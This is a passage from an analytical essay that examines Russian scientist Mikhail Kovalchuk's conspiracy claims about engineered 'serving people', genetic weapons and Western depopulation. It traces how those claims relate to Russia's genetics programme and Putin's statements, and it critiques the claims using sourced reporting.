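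Ukrainian coverage warrants more caution because Ukraine is at war with Russia and its government gains when Russian officials look deranged. *Top Russian Nuclear Scientist Claims West Plans to Kill 90% of Humanity*, by Litnarovych and Frolova, appeared in UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian state backs. It covers a speech Kovalchuk gave to teachers in October 2025, which the Russian outlet Agentstvo had reported. The privately owned Kyiv Post quoted much the same words and reported that commentators compared them to extreme conspiracy theories, though it understated his age by two years. Neither article mentions the 2015 speech, so they are evidence of Kovalchuk's later reputation, not of what the senators heard.

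### Kovalchuk's answers

Kovalchuk came closest to replying in a 2016 TASS interview. Vandenko reminded him of the serving human and of another claim from the same session, that artificial cells could become a weapon of mass destruction against a particular ethnic group. Kovalchuk neither defended nor retracted these claims, and started talking about the brain drain instead.

He said that a state needs intellect to be strong, and that it is easier to recruit the best minds from around the world than to educate its own. He thought it even better for a state to control the world's science from one centre, so that researchers thousands of kilometres away do what it needs without leaving home. He concluded that Russia must "put up resistance or be prepared to get enslaved".

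This might be a milder version of the serving human, in which the servants are foreign scientists controlled through grants and journals. This complaint is more plausible, but it doesn't involve a new subspecies, and Kovalchuk did not say he had meant the earlier claim as a metaphor.

His main example was the Hirsch index, a measure of a scientist's influence. A researcher has an index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Kovalchuk objected that an American professor had devised it and that it rates Russians by what the United States values. Nationality isn't part of the formula, but the databases used to calculate the index favour journals in English, which puts Russian journals at a disadvantage. The Russian government chose to use such measures itself. In May 2012 Putin signed a decree that set a target for Russia's share of the papers in Web of Science, one of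 those databases.

Vandenko then asked why so many colleagues were sceptical. Kovalchuk answered that people always resist what is new. He said that academics protested in chorus when Putin held a meeting on nanotechnology at the Kurchatov Institute in April 2007, and that the loudest of them had since become enthusiasts. Even if that is true, resistance to one good idea doesn't show that the next one is good. The plans discussed at that meeting have had mixed results. Russia helped build the European X-ray laser near Hamburg, which opened in 2017 and works well, but Rusnano, the state nanotechnology company, had to ask its creditors to restructure its debts in 2021.

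He also took the opposition personally, saying that some colleagues were creating obstacles and that they might be fighting him but were hurting science. He did not answer the Science Council's questions about prototypes, world-class teams or who would lose money.

Kovalchuk and Oleg Naraykin later argued in the journal *Security Index* for controlling convergent technologies early, PIR Center reported. This partly answers the complaint that Kovalchuk had offered the senators only a technological race. Such controls would be awkward for his own Kurchatov Institute, because other countries could hardly accept them unless they applied there too.

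## Did the ideas persist in Kovalchuk's later statements and in Russian policy?

Russian officials had worried about foreign interest in Russian genes for at least eight years when Kovalchuk addressed the senators. In 2007 Russia banned the export of biological samples, reportedly after a warning from the head of the FSB. The ban caused trouble for ordinary drug trials, because companies that test a drug in several countries often send patients' blood to one central laboratory so that the results are comparable. Meduza reports that FSB officers also began inspecting firms that ran such trials for Western clients. The authorities later lifted the ban, then brought it back in 2017.

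Putin had also raised the subject before the speech, listing genetic weapons among the arms of the future in 2012. According to the Kennan Institute's *Health and Security in Russia*, he described such weapons as comparable with nuclear ones but "more 'acceptable' in political and military terms".

### Who was collecting the samples?

The 2017 scare seems to have started when RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported that the US government was seeking samples of RNA and joint fluid from Russians. The buyer was a US Air Force medical unit studying joint disease. An Air Force spokesman explained that the supplier's first batch happened to come from Russia, so the healthy samples used for comparison had to come from there too. Researchers normally take both sets of samples from the same population so that they can tell which differences come from the disease.

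At a meeting of the presidential human rights council on 30 October 2017, Igor Borisov, who ran an organisation concerned with electoral rights, asked Putin why so many outsiders were filming Russian voters. Putin replied that pictures were one thing, but somebody was collecting biological material from different ethnic groups all over the country, and doing it "systematically and professionally", in Global Voices' translation. He didn't say who was doing it or mention a weapon. The independent news site Mediazona used the theme from *The X-Files* when it asked its readers to help it understand the president.

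A biologist at Moscow State University, whom Global Voices also quotes, called the genetic weapon "a repulsive lie". The biologist said that people are too similar, though at absurd expense somebody might design a weapon against a tiny group that had not mixed with anyone for a thousand years. Russians are not such a group. Most common genetic variants occur in many populations and differ only in frequency. If 70 per cent of Russians and 50 per cent of Germans carried a variant, a virus that attacked only carriers would spare 30 per cent of Russians and strike half of all Germans. Ancestry tests get around this overlap by combining hundreds or thousands of variants in a statistical calculation, which a virus cannot do.

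The idea has also appeared outside Russia. In 1999, the British Medical Association warned that weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups might become possible as knowledge of the genome grew. But even the pro-Kremlin outlet LifeNews said, in an article published on the day of Putin's remark, that genetic weapons were not imminent.

The suspicion has nevertheless had serious consequences. In December 2024 a Russian court sentenced Gene Spector, a Russian-born American who had chaired a medical supply company, to fifteen years for espionage. The FSB accused him of passing biomedical information to the Pentagon for a "high-speed genetic screening system" of Russia's population. The trial was closed, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence.

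In June 2026 Kovalchuk was still calling for tighter controls. He told the state news site Vesti that Russia must stop the collection of genetic material on its territory, which he called a kind of "scanning", and said that legislators were already dealing with it. He also wanted a database covering crops and farm animals, partly open to scientists and partly restricted, which is sensible enough as agricultural policy. A law of December 2022 had already provided for a national database of genetic information, with his own institute, the Kurchatov Institute, as operator.

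### The federal genetics programme

The government made genetics a priority three years after the speech, when Putin ordered a national programme in November 2018. In 2019 it allocated 127 billion roubles, about $1.7 billion, over seven years. *From gene bombs to classroom curriculum*, a Meduza investigation by Reiter, Ershov and Rustamova (2021), estimated that total state spending on genetics could reach 230 billion roubles. It found that Putin supervised the work personally and had put relatives and friends, including his eldest daughter, the endocrinologist Maria Vorontsova, in charge of overseeing it.

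The Kurchatov Institute leads the programme. A source in the genetic technologies sector told The Bell that making genetics a national priority was Kovalchuk's idea. The claim is plausible, given his access to Putin and his institute's gains, but it comes from one anonymous person. The source also didn't credit the speech, and Kovalchuk had many chances to persuade Putin in private.

Russia had other good reasons to start a genetics programme. CRISPR had made gene editing cheap, and Russian laboratories were well behind those in the United States and China. The programme's official priorities were biosecurity, agriculture, medicine and industrial microbiology, which would be unremarkable in most countries' research plans. Rosneft, the state oil company, agreed to pay for a genetic research centre, at a cost of up to $1 billion according to BBC reporting cited by The Bell. The programme's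 managers also planned to collect genetic material from hundreds of thousands of Russians. Putin had earlier been alarmed because he thought foreigners were collecting such material.

Kovalchuk had asked the senators for convergent science, and the record on that is mixed. The genetics programme's funding averages about 18 billion roubles a year, slightly below the lower end of what the January 2016 draft would have moved into convergence, but it went to one field with recognisable products. His other favourite term, "nature-like technologies", did better. The national science strategy that Putin approved in December 2016 named these technologies as an area of long-term research, and in November 2023 Putin signed a decree on developing them. These documents are better evidence of Kovalchuk's influence than the genetics programme because the vocabulary is so distinctively his, but neither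 depends on the idea of a serving human for its justification.

Other policies overlap with the speech but have different origins. The 2020 law on biological security and the "Sanitary Shield" programme, with its fifteen high-protection laboratories and 241 border checkpoints, came out of the COVID-19 pandemic. The ban on "child-free propaganda" that Putin signed in November 2024 fits Kovalchuk's complaint about ideas that go against nature, but it extended a campaign that began before he spoke, with the 2013 law against telling children about "non-traditional" relationships.

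### Putin's engineered soldier

A remark by Putin comes closer to Kovalchuk's "serving human" than any Russian policy does. At a youth festival in Sochi on 21 October 2017, nine days before his comments about biological samples, Putin said people might soon be able to create a human with chosen traits, such as a brilliant mathematician or musician, or a soldier who fought without fear, compassion, regret or pain. He said this could be worse than a nuclear bomb.

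Putin returned to the subject in February 2024 in an interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He spoke of a "specialised human being", an engineered athlete, scientist or soldier, and compared advances in genetics with the arrival of nuclear weapons. Like Kovalchuk, he thought that nobody could stop the research. But he concluded, unlike Kovalchuk, that governments would have to agree on rules for genetics and artificial intelligence, just as the nuclear powers had negotiated once they understood the danger.

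This is a milder and more reasonable version of Kovalchuk's fear. Putin did not accuse any country of breeding such people, and most of the people he imagined would be given extra abilities, not stripped of self-awareness like the serving human. Only the soldier closely resembles the serving human, since a commander could use him without worrying about his conscience. Putin may have got the idea from Kovalchuk, but genetically engineered soldiers are common in science fiction, and no published evidence shows where he got it.

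### From servants to surplus people

Kovalchuk became more extreme. At a financial technology forum in November 2022, he said the "atomic umbrella" protecting Russia was decaying because enemies would "kill you and me in a different way". McLaren-Kennedy (2022), citing TASS, reports that he predicted a form of COVID that would kill nine in ten people it infected. In September 2024, according to Litnarovych and Frolova, he said Western countries were reducing their own populations by promoting LGBT values and childlessness, and would kill the remaining people with biological weapons. He considered this threat worse because it was hidden, and thought only education could counter it.

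On 1 October 2025 he delivered this message at a forum of class teachers in Moscow. He spoke for thirteen minutes on a panel with the culture minister, Olga Lyubimova, and Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to Putin. More than 1,000 people attended and about 325,000 watched online. Litnarovych and Frolova give the fullest account, and the Kyiv Post adds quotations.

Kovalchuk began by saying that robots would soon work better than people, so the West "understands that huge numbers of people are becoming unnecessary". He claimed it had therefore introduced LGBT values to prevent reproduction, and offered the child-free family to anyone who did not accept them. Within a generation or two, he said, these people would have no descendants. He added that a virus with 90 per cent mortality would "mow down" the rest, and that Western elites did not regard them as human.

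Headlines turned this into a plan to kill 90 per cent of humanity. In the published quotations, 90 per cent is the death rate of the virus, and Kovalchuk gave no figure for how many people the elites meant to remove. But he said only a small number would be left, so the headlines are close to his meaning.

| | Federation Council, 2015 | Teachers' forum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Intervention in human evolution | Robots that replace workers |
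| Fate of ordinary people | Life as engineered servants | Childlessness, or death from a virus |
| Reproduction | Under outside control | Discouraged until families die out |
| The culprit | The United States, by implication | The West, by name |
| What Russia needs | Convergent science and education | Strength, patriotism, the army and the navy |

Kovalchuk's distrust of childless families and LGBT people carried over almost unchanged, as did his belief in masters who look down on everybody else. But in his 2015 account the masters needed workers so badly that they would redesign the species to get obedient ones, and by 2025 he had them replacing workers with machines and wanting the workers gone. Kovalchuk was already predicting the deadly virus before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so that prediction cannot have come from the recent AI boom, though a defender could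 attribute the changed view of workers to ten years of new technology.

The new version also implies that the US is trying to stop its people reproducing, which does not fit a law the US government passed in July 2025 to put $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. A virus could also infect the people the elites need. The elites would have to vaccinate those people in advance, keep that secret, and hope that the virus did not mutate beyond the vaccine's protection.

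### Artificial intelligence

At the same forum, Kovalchuk said that AI was dividing the world into rich and poor and was connected with wars over energy. He described dependence on digital devices as a "digital gulag". Data centres do use a great deal of electricity, and his complaint about energy had already reached schools. In November 2024 the Education Ministry rewrote a patriotic lesson around Putin's remarks on AI, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new ‘patriotic’ lesson for high schoolers* (2024). The materials offered to teachers included a video of Kovalchuk discussing AI's demand for energy and the struggle for resources.

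In August 2026 Kovalchuk told the state news agency RIA Novosti that AI showed how wrongly engineers had built computers, returning to his old comparison between silicon and the brain. A month later, in a documentary film about his life, he said that the "IQ" of AI was falling because mediocre programmers had taken over from the clever people who invented it. Vesti quotes him as saying that AI can do only what people have taught it and cannot think of anything new. He was wrong, because AI systems had by then solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. He conceded that AI was unique for the mass of average tasks. That fits his claim about surplus people, since he expects ordinary workers to become unnecessary.

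### The serving human returns

In October 2026 Kovalchuk used the phrase again in an interview for the first issue of *Politika*, a journal edited by the political commentator Dmitry Simes. Kommersant reported that the issue was about war, had a print run of 999 copies and went free to a closed list of readers. Simes wrote that he intended the journal mainly for people who make, analyse and report on Russian policy. State media soon carried Kovalchuk's remarks to a wider audience.

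Much of the interview was familiar. Vesti, citing TASS, reported that Kovalchuk called the nuclear arsenal Russia's main "talisman" but said its protection was weakening, because about ten states now had the bomb and people born after 1945 knew war only from television and computer games. He also said that the Pentagon had taken control of disease-monitoring services in former Soviet republics and set up dozens of laboratories there. According to the radio station Govorit Moskva, he added that scientists were modifying viruses under cover of civilian research.

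The United States did pay for laboratories in those countries, including Georgia and Ukraine, under a programme originally set up to secure Soviet weapons and dangerous materials. Russia has not shown that the laboratories make weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. When Russia asked the Council that November to investigate, only China voted with it. Kovalchuk has sometimes been more careful. In a December interview on state television, reported in TASS's *Risks of creating bioweapons remain, but those must be prevented*, he warned that new biology could produce weapons indistinguishable from natural pathogens and called for prevention. Many Western specialists share this concern.

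Vesti's report of 9 October has the passage on serving people. Kovalchuk said that AI would not create enough jobs to replace those it destroyed, so the world needed fewer people, and that the West was deliberately shrinking its own population. He also said that genetics made new kinds of biological weapon possible, including "serving people" who would perform strictly defined functions for Western elites. Most of this is the reporter's paraphrase, but the Russian phrase, *sluzhebnye lyudi*, is the plural of the one he used in 2015, and the masters are now identified as Western.

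The interview thus combined the servants of Kovalchuk's 2015 speech and the surplus people of 2025 in a single theory. The two ideas are compatible if elites want a small number of engineered humans for work that machines do badly. In the published reports, he did not explain what that work would be, or why elites would breed servants when they already had capable robots and many unemployed people.
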